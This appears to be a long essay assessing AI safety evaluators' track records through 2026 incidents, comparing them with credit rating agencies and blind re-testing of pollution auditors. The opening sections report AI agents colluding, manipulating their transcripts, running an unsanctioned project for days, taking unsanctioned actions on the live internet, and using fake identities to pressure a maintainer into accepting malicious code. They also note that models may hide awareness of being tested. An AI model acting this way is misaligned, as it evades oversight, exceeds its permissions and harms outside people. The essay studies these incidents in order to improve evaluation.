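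METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that on its second-to-last day the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their transcripts. A two-day investigation would probably have missed them. Cotra also lists five things she was "very wrong about" at the start, including the number of agents and their goals.

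This work produced a fairly detailed account of what the agents did, but much less about why they did it. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour, but that was outside the investigators' remit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators in a fuller inquiry should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say which earlier test should have revealed the problem.

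### Whom the attack counts against

Apollo Research is the most obvious candidate, because it gave a reassuring verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR estimates that only about 5 per cent of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. OpenAI had also switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

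Apollo had also warned that its results were hard to interpret. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo said the model might be less aware of being tested, or its awareness might just be less visible. Because Apollo hedged its verdict and the model played a small part, an observer should multiply Apollo's odds by something close to 1, not by 0.25.

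Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the attack because such tests have three general limits. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

The first two limits fit this case well, because the attack began in an internal test, mostly involved an unreleased model, and depended on weaknesses in how OpenAI separated its agents. Still, "could not have caught" seems too strong. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack, and later that month the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents in its tests collaborate without permission and act against real outsiders. An evaluator that had given impossible tasks to many agents at once might well have seen a warning sign.

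METR may deserve some credit for warning in its May 2026 report that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Two months later, hundreds of agents at OpenAI pursued a project of their own for days before the company noticed. But METR gave no probability, and it is debatable whether these agents were a rogue deployment, because they were running in a test that OpenAI had started itself. METR also helped establish what happened, and an evaluator shouldn't decide whether its own prediction came true.

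The attack counts most clearly against OpenAI's own containment and monitoring. It took six days on site to investigate, and it adds no clear miss and at most a partial find to the outside evaluators' record. A similar attack would be more informative about evaluators now that Apollo Research has a team inside OpenAI, if that team could see the relevant part.

### Accidents in evaluators' own tests

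Two evaluators also had accidents in the same month. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Irregular.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

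AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice, but had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider this risk as models improved. Its general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

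At Irregular, the models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

These accidents show that both evaluators had weak containment, which is a different skill from finding flaws. An evaluator could fail to contain an agent and still be right about what the agent can do. But one of AISI's errors does affect its measurements. In some runs, badly configured instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, so a failure in those runs would be weak evidence about the agent's ability. AISI found this error while investigating the accident, and similar errors may have gone unnoticed in evaluations without one. AISI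 is now auditing its past evaluations for comparable behaviour and plans to have METR review the incident. Observers rarely get this kind of follow-up on evaluations that appeared to go well.

*The evaluations were never sealed* (2026), from the small blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, counted seven such incidents disclosed by 6 August and linked five of them, across three developers, to Irregular. Each of those developers, looking only at its own cases, might have seen only bad luck. But the pooled count can mislead because it doesn't show how many tests Irregular ran. If Irregular ran most tests of this kind, five out of seven might be about what one would expect. OpenAI also says that Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers from the same testing environment, so several of the five may come from one mistake.

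Judging evaluators by their public records also risks punishing candour, because an evaluator that never looked for accidents would have a cleaner record. AISI's record includes this accident because its security team noticed the traffic and the institute published its mistakes about a week later.

### Verdicts that someone could check

Evaluators have made a few public claims that are specific enough to score. The most useful are probably in METR's late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's "time horizon" at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it completes half the time software tasks that would take a human expert that long. METR wrote that if the existing trend held, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case. It concluded that further development along this trend posed little risk, over the next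 six months, of AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or of models surviving independently of humans.

The time-horizon forecast is hard to score. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That is close to the forecast's worst-case limit, a month early, but the forecast was about OpenAI's models. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval also ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could easily be on either side of the limit. METR had also changed the test in its 2026 update, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*).

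ErnestScribbler (2026), an outsider, has since re-analysed METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The speed at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less stable. One plausible kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 12 hours into anything from about 5 to 28. The re-analysis was possible because METR publishes a lot of its data, though ErnestScribbler had to ask for more to test one remaining source of bias.

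METR's conclusion about risk was probably right. Its own study of Anthropic in October 2026 put progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, far short of tenfold, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a correct verdict like this is only weak evidence that an evaluator is good, because a poor one would probably have reached it too. If a good evaluator had a 99 per cent chance of being right and a poor one had a 95 per cent chance, it would take more than 70 correct verdicts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an evaluator was good.

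The verdict also depended on two conditions. METR excluded major breakthroughs, and it relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that the company had not trained the model in ways that would make the results misleading. If a breakthrough had happened or an assurance had been false, METR could fairly have said that its forecast no longer applied. These conditions are reasonable, but someone has to decide afterwards whether they held.

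Irregular's verdict on the same model has been questioned, but nobody has established whether it was right. Irregular found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good at hacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the release, calls this weird, given that the model had scored 76 per cent, 80 per cent and seven out of eight on three of OpenAI's tests. Somebody would have to run both models on the same new tasks to find out whether Irregular was wrong or measured something different.

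The clearest example of a scored forecast is one that the forecaster checked herself. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of it being above 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". This was a personal forecast, not a METR verdict, but anyone can check it because it gave numbers and a date.

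Checking it may still be difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. After the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra also predicted that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would likely be capable of setting up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. If nobody discovers one by then, the prediction could still be correct, because agents may be capable of it without doing it, or may do it unnoticed.

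## What credit ratings show about public and private records

AI evaluators have made too few checkable predictions for anyone to know whether a public record would make them more careful. Credit rating agencies have made hundreds of thousands of predictions about how likely a company or bond is to fail to repay what it owes. The largest agencies publish their grades, and investors later see who defaulted. The companies and banks whose debt the agencies grade also choose and pay them. If a public record is enough to keep paid evaluators accurate, it should have kept these agencies accurate.

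Credit ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, and each step, such as from BBB to BBB−, is called a notch. Ratings of BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and lower ones are "speculative" or "junk". Regulators and investment funds use these ratings in their rules, so a one-notch difference can determine who may buy a bond.

### Who pays for a rating

John Moody started grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors in a printed manual. For the next six decades, rating agencies made their money from the investors who read their ratings. In the early 1970s they switched to charging the issuer, the company or bank that borrows the money. Becker and Milbourn (2011) report one explanation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, that cheap photocopying let subscribers share ratings with people who hadn't paid. By 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging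 corporate issuers up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

An investor who pays for ratings loses money when they are wrong and can cancel the subscription. An issuer wants a high grade because a high grade lowers the interest it pays. The agencies have always answered that their reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. Thomas McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said in 1995 that preserving the track record was "our bread and butter".

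Even honest agencies can produce misleading ratings if issuers go "rating shopping", which means asking several agencies for a preliminary view and paying only for the best one. Suppose three unbiased agencies grade a bond independently, and each is equally likely to grade it one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low. The issuer will publish the highest grade, and the chance that this grade is too high is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

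Becker and Milbourn argue that shopping for favorable ratings matters little for ordinary US corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all of them whether or not the issuer pays. Both agencies can work from the company's published accounts. For complicated products they need private information, so an issuer can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding that information. The developer of an unreleased AI model can likewise prevent an unwelcome evaluation by withholding access to the model.

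### How a default table scores an agency

One case isn't enough to judge a credit rating. If a company rated B defaults, the agency may still have been right, because it expected some companies rated B to default. Analysts therefore track every company that held a given grade on a certain date and count how many default over several years. In S&P's long-run record, the share of companies that defaulted within five years was roughly 0.3 per cent for those rated AAA, 1.5 per cent for BBB, 16 per cent for B and nearly half for CCC.

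A table like this tests whether lower-rated companies default more often and whether each grade's default rate is close to what investors expect. If the five-year default rate for BBB companies rose to 4 per cent, the grades might still be in the right order, but a pension fund whose rules allow BBB bonds would be taking much more risk than its trustees intended. The results also depend on the period measured. An agency that cut every failing company to CCC only a month before it defaulted would look excellent over one month and poor over five years.

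The table draws on a long public record, but it gives the weakest evidence about AAA, the grade investors trust most. Out of 1,000 AAA companies, about three should default within five years. If the agency had been careless and the true risk was twice as high, the expected number would be six, and luck could easily explain the difference. Among 1,000 BBB companies, the same doubling would mean 30 defaults instead of 15, which is hard to put down to luck.

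### The AAA mortgage securities

In the early 2000s, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, and the top layers lost money only if very many borrowers stopped paying at once. Banks then pooled middle layers from many deals into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into layers too. The rating agencies rated most of the top layers AAA.

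The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six American companies had that rating. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P estimated that an AAA-rated collateralised debt obligation (CDO) had a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, but later internally recorded a default rate of about 28 per cent.

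A downgrade is only the same agency's revised opinion, though, and for the simpler securities, losses were milder than the downgrades suggested. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) tracked payments on US mortgage securities without government backing and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent of their value on average by the end of 2013. That is far more than holders of AAA corporate bonds were used to, but not a collapse. So even in finance, how badly a rating agency failed can depend on whether one counts downgrades or losses.

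Moody's and S&P had each graded corporate debt for most of a century before the housing crash, but their records gave investors no warning about their ratings of mortgage securities. These securities were new, and house prices had risen for almost all of their short history. Borrowers in trouble could sell the house or refinance, so careless ratings held up as well as careful ones. The first informative test came when house prices fell nationwide, and it affected thousands of ratings at once.

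The agencies had also earned their reputation by grading companies, which involves reading accounts and judging managers. Grading a mortgage security instead requires estimating how many borrowers in different cities will default together. Investors saw the same letter grades used for both and assumed they meant the same thing.

Money may also have influenced the ratings. Moody's total revenue grew nearly fivefold between 1997 and 2007. According to the commission, rating securities built from pools of loans brought in a third of its revenue in 2000 and 44 per cent in 2006. Much of this business came from a fairly small group of banks that could take it elsewhere. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan (2012) found that mortgage securities from large issuers later fell further in price than similar securities from small ones, mainly among those sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Investors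 had demanded slightly higher interest on the large issuers' securities when they were first sold, so some investors apparently suspected that big clients got more generous ratings.

### When honesty pays

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a mathematical model to test the agencies' claim that their reputation keeps them honest. Investors in the model don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or is opportunistic and behaves well only when honesty is profitable. They trust it more after each highly rated product that succeeds, and a failure can destroy that trust. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes a major source of income, an opportunistic agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation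 is good enough.

A much simpler calculation gives the flavour of the condition. Let *B* be an agency's yearly income from ordinary ratings, and *C* its yearly income from complex products if it is honest. By passing bad products as well, it can earn an extra *kC* this year. There is a probability *p* that this comes to light, in which case it loses all its future business. If it discounts future income at a yearly rate *r*, that business is worth (*B* + *C*) / *r*, so honesty pays when

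*kC* ≤ *p* (*B* + *C*) / *r*

Suppose lax ratings would double the agency's income from complex products (*k* = 1) and have a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. With $100 million from ordinary ratings and $20 million from complex ones, the agency would gain $20 million by cheating and lose $24 million on average, so it stays honest. If its complex business grows to $50 million, it would gain $50 million by cheating and lose $30 million on average, so it cheats. With these numbers, the agency stays honest only if ordinary ratings bring in at least four times as much as complex ones.

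The probability of exposure matters even more than the mix of business. If that probability rose from 2 to 10 per cent, the average cost of cheating in the second case would be $150 million, and the agency would stay honest. Reputation therefore deters cheating least where mistakes take longest to surface, which is discouraging for evaluators who judge whether a model might one day deceive its developer.

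Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation changes with the economy. In a boom, fees are high, few securities default, and skilled analysts are expensive to keep, so an agency gains the most from carelessness and is least likely to be caught.

Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps ratings sound, although issuers can still bias the published ratings by hiding those they dislike. They think regulators did more damage by tying capital requirements to ratings than issuers did by paying for them. On this view, buyers who want a high grade for regulatory reasons stop caring whether it is accurate, so an agency gains nothing from a reputation for accuracy.

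An episode in 2011 also casts doubt on the idea that losing its reputation makes an agency stricter. S&P withdrew its ratings from a large commercial mortgage deal at the last minute because of a problem with its methods, and issuers largely stopped hiring it for such deals. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker (2020) found that S&P then gave more generous ratings than its competitors and won back business. S&P had to win over issuers, who like generous ratings.

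### Whether competition helps

Politicians have often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the rise of Fitch, the third large agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could use data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch had become a serious rival.

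S&P's and Moody's ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter controls. The ratings also became less informative. Their link to the interest rates that bond buyers demanded was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high than in those where it was low. In one test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

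Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries. Company accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, which suggests that those companies were not simply harder to judge. But Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). After adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the other agencies' grades.

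Later work on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings of countries rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

Who pays the new competitor may matter more. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that then sold its ratings to investors, began to cover the same company. Competition from an agency paid by investors apparently made S&P more careful, though a rival paid by issuers may have made it more generous. For AI, this suggests that a second evaluator would do more good if someone other than the developer chose and paid it.

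Mathis and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for ratings that they call "platform pays", in which the issuer would pay a central platform that would choose the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar scheme for complex products, but the final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which never adopted it. The AI clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 is based on the same idea.

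### Better statistics after the crisis

The SEC made it easier to compare agencies. A 2006 law required officially recognised agencies to publish performance statistics, but each could choose its own method. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, they all publish tables in the same format, covering one, three and ten years. For each starting grade, the tables show the share of ratings that moved to each of the other grades, ended in default or repayment, or were withdrawn by the agency. Withdrawals are included because an agency could otherwise improve its record by withdrawing a company's rating shortly before the company defaulted. Agencies must also publish the histories of individual ratings in machine-readable form, usually after a year's delay if the issuer paid for the rating.

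These rules let any patient outsider build a track record for each agency, but there is little evidence that they have made ratings more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) compared corporate ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered the reforms and exposed agencies to more legal risk. After the Act, ratings were lower, false warnings were more common, and rating changes moved bond and share prices less. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating more pessimistically. But the study's data end in 2012, so it is better evidence about the threat of lawsuits and penalties than about the tables.

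Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argued that the reforms had failed and that the big agencies still produced little useful information. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Credit Rating Inflation*, found that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade companies whose loans become more expensive after a downgrade, especially the agencies' most profitable clients. This continued after S&P and Moody's paid about $1.4 billion and $860 million, respectively, to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings. The banks that make the loans allow for the bias when they set prices, but investors who buy the loans later mostly don't, even though the agencies' records are public.

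### Ratings that the public never sees

Agencies also issue private ratings, which they show only to the issuer and a limited set of investors, usually under a confidentiality agreement. These ratings are the closest match in finance to a confidential AI evaluation.

American life insurers are the main buyers of privately rated bonds. Their regulators use each bond's grade to decide how much capital the insurer must hold against it. A $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, and one rated BB+ requires more than twice as much. At the end of 2025, life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets, which was 12 per cent of their rated credit, up from less than 2 per cent in 2018. Most of the ratings come from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar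 DBRS.

State regulators coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its Securities Valuation Office also grades some bonds, which gave the NAIC an unusual chance to compare confidential ratings with its own. In 2023, 109 securities moved from a grade by the office to a private rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that about 97 per cent of them got a better grade and that the average improvement was 2.74 notches. The gap had been 2.375 notches in 2020.

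Smaller agencies were more generous: the DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the gap as 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. The averages imply that small agencies rated roughly three-quarters of the 109 securities, so the figure for large agencies depends on fewer than 30. In 17 of the 109 cases, the new grade moved a security from junk to investment grade.

The agencies objected strongly. KBRA pointed out that the NAIC had looked at only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. How those 109 were selected is a more serious problem than the size of the sample. An insurer has no reason to replace the office's grade with a private one that is the same or worse, so nearly all the securities that moved would have better grades even if the agencies were unbiased. This makes the 97 per cent weak evidence. The size of the gap is better evidence, because nearly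 three notches is a lot for selection alone to produce. The comparison also can't show which side was right, because the NAIC's office might be too strict.

The NAIC then withdrew the study. NAIC (2025) explained in a notice dated 15 May that the report needed "further editorial work" and that readers could misconstrue such information. KBRA, however, dates the retraction to 2024. By June 2026 the NAIC had not published a new version. The NAIC, a trusted body, had compared private ratings with its own and published the results, and the rating firms it was judging objected until it removed the comparison from its website.

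### Looking at losses instead of opinions

*Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, found that assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public rating. A private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. Losses were rare in both groups, at under 1 per cent, but the economy was fairly healthy during the period studied.

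Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) replied for KBRA, which earns money from private ratings. They object that the study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults, and treats a write-down of one dollar like one of several million. They add that the strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, only about a tenth of the privately rated total, and that the study's estimate of the extra capital insurers need, about $4 billion, is roughly 0.5 per cent of the capital they have. These are fair points about the size of the problem, but they don't explain why privately rated assets did worse.

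Another of their objections matters more for judging the agencies. The Columbia data don't identify which agency issued each private rating. The study can therefore suggest that private ratings as a group are too generous, but it can't show whether this is true of Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS alike or of only one of them. As a result, careful agencies get no credit and careless ones suffer no harm. Morningstar also complained about the missing names.

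*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that privately rated bonds tend to come from riskier companies, by comparing bonds from the same company in the same quarter. The privately rated ones had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated ones. Among bonds with the same grade, privately rated ones also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest, roughly the usual difference between BBB and BB. Buyers evidently didn't consider private and public grades equivalent.

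*Market Knows Best* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also finds that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, but attributes a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling them quickly, for which investors demand higher interest. The different methods all show that private ratings are too high, but it remains unclear whether the hidden risk of default is closer to one notch or three.

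Secrecy may not be the only cause of inflated private ratings. These ratings come more often from small agencies, and their readers are insurers that save money when the grade is high. Investors who paid John Moody for his manual also got information that others lacked, but they wanted it to be accurate. Insurers' response to a 2021 rule change shows how strongly their incentives matter. Until then, bonds rated AAA and A− had the same capital charge of 0.39 per cent. Regulators split the scale more finely, lowering the charge to 0.16 per cent for AAA and raising it to 1.02 per cent for A−. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the insurers with most to lose from the change then bought more privately rated bonds, but did not shift in the same way into privately sold bonds with public ratings. Correcting for inflated grades removed about half of the apparent improvement in the safety of their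 portfolios.

### Regulators start to check the agencies

The NAIC has given itself more access to private ratings. Insurers have had to send it the rating letters since 2018 and a report explaining each rating since 2022. Compliance was poor at first. NAIC (2025) noted that a "very large number" of private ratings lacked the required report at the end of the previous year, and proposed that a rating should stop counting if the insurer had not filed a new report within 90 days of the agency confirming or changing the rating.

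In August 2024 the NAIC also adopted a rule that lets its staff challenge ratings, one bond at a time, if they consider a rating an unreasonable measure of risk. KBRA's *Private Credit* describes a delay to the planned January 2026 start, but NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the power is now operational.

A more ambitious plan, which the NAIC and the consultancy PwC published in draft in May 2026, would test the agencies themselves using statistics and a review of each agency's methods. An agency with persistent problems could lose the right to have its ratings count. Existing agencies would keep provisional acceptance for 36 months. Insurance Asset Risk (2026) reports that the NAIC's records lacked some of the data needed for the test, so PwC had to ask each agency to fill the known gaps.

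Insurers, agencies and others sent in about 90 pages of objections, according to *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026). Fitch wanted regulators to judge agencies by their history of defaults and rating changes. S&P and KBRA warned against treating disagreement with other agencies as a sign of poor work, and S&P thought this might lead agencies to copy each other. The concern is reasonable because disagreement alone doesn't show whether an agency has made a mistake or spotted a problem the others missed. But Fitch's alternative is hardest to apply to the new and private assets that most worry regulators, because these assets often have little history. In August the NAIC sent the draft back for revision.

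The regulators remain under pressure. The US Treasury has announced consultations on private ratings, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned in May that private credit has not been tested by a long downturn. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC defended its supervision in a September reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

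### What carries over to AI evaluators

Several of these lessons apply to AI evaluators fairly directly:

- Readers who trust an evaluator's verdicts on scheming because of its record on software flaws would be making the mistake that buyers of AAA mortgage securities made.
- A handful of developers build the most capable models, so each one matters more to an evaluator, even an unpaid one, than any single bank did to Moody's.
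- If a regulator or insurer starts to reward developers for a good confidential evaluation, demand for lenient evaluators will probably grow. Finer scales and larger rewards would strengthen the temptation, as they did for life insurers.
- Any shared record of confidential evaluations has to identify the evaluator in each case. Otherwise it can damage or improve the reputation of the whole field without helping anyone choose between its members.

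Other features of credit rating have no counterpart in AI. In a typical year, about a hundred rated companies default worldwide. Each default has a date and a fairly clear definition, and all the big agencies have graded most of those companies on nearly the same scale. Serious harms from AI are much rarer and more disputed, so AI evaluators would need far longer to build a comparable record. Even with the rating agencies' long record, investors in 2007 got no warning from it.

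Buyers also demanded extra interest on privately graded bonds, which let researchers see that the grades were too generous long before most of the bonds had time to default. No market sets a daily price on the risk that a particular model will deceive its developer, so an evaluator's leniency could stay hidden until something goes wrong.

The comparison is too harsh on AI evaluators in one respect. Rating agencies are businesses and are modelled as caring only about profit, whereas METR and Transluce are nonprofits whose staff mostly chose the work because they worry about AI. Both have published findings that developers would have preferred not to see. This is a reason to expect more honesty from them than from a rating agency with the same incentives, but it may not apply to the commercial firms that would enter the field if outside evaluation became compulsory.

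## What blind re-testing reveals about evaluators

A blind re-test can expose a lenient verdict on an AI model before the model causes harm. A second team evaluates the same model without knowing the first team's conclusion, and an organiser compares the two verdicts.

### How a blind re-test works

The organiser draws a random sample from a list of finished evaluations. If it picked suspicious cases instead, as the PCAOB mostly does when it inspects audits, evaluators would look worse than they are. The second team gets the same system, question and access as the first, but not the first team's report. It might search less hard if it knew the model had passed, and it would know where to look if it knew about a flaw.

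Evaluators should know that re-tests happen, but not which evaluations the organiser will pick. If the organiser re-tests one in five, an evaluator that leaves a serious finding out of one report has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a re-test. If the evaluator leaves serious findings out of ten reports, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A fairly small programme could therefore deter habitual leniency, if the second team is good enough to find what the first left out.

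### Why agreement is not accuracy

Imagine that two teams examine the same 100 systems, of which 30 have a real flaw, and that neither team raises any false alarms.

| Verdicts | Systems | Systems with a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams report a flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first team does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second team does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither team does | 80 | 10 |

Each team found only 15 of the 30 flaws, a detection rate of 50 per cent, even though the teams agreed on 90 of the 100 systems. Both teams missed the same ten flaws, perhaps because they used similar tests.

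Agreement can also come from luck. Two teams that each picked five systems at random and called them flawed would agree on about 90 per cent of systems too, because both would pass nearly everything. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, each team reports a flaw in 15 per cent of systems. If each team chose those systems at random, both would report a flaw in 2.25 per cent of systems (0.15 × 0.15) and both would pass 72.25 per cent (0.85 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 74.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and two teams choosing at random would score about 0.

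Kappa corrects for luck but not for shared blind spots. The two teams missed ten flawed systems, but an organiser who estimated that number from the overlap between their findings would get only two or three. The second team found 10 of the first team's 15 flawed systems, which suggests that it finds two-thirds of all flawed systems. It found 15 in total, so there should be about 15 / (2/3), or 22.5, and the teams found 20 between them. This estimate assumes that the flaws one team misses are no harder than average for the other to find, which is wrong if both use the same methods. The organiser should therefore choose a second team with different tools and training.

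When the teams disagree, someone has to work out which was right. This is easiest when the second team finds something that a third party can test, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. No such test can show that a model has no flaws.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that re-testing can improve evaluators' reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

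Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. On paper, auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) a year. Doing the job properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

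The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
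- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

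The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. The back-checks were independent but may not have been blind, because Duflo and colleagues do not say in the main text whether the colleges' staff knew the auditors' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors, and they kept the results from the regulator. This let them compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

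Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently invented figures that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. Some plants may have run their filters only for the auditor's visit, which they knew about in advance. This could explain part of the gap, but it would be unlikely to put so many plants just under the limit.

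Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The reform cut this gap by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued. Under the reform, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-check readings.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

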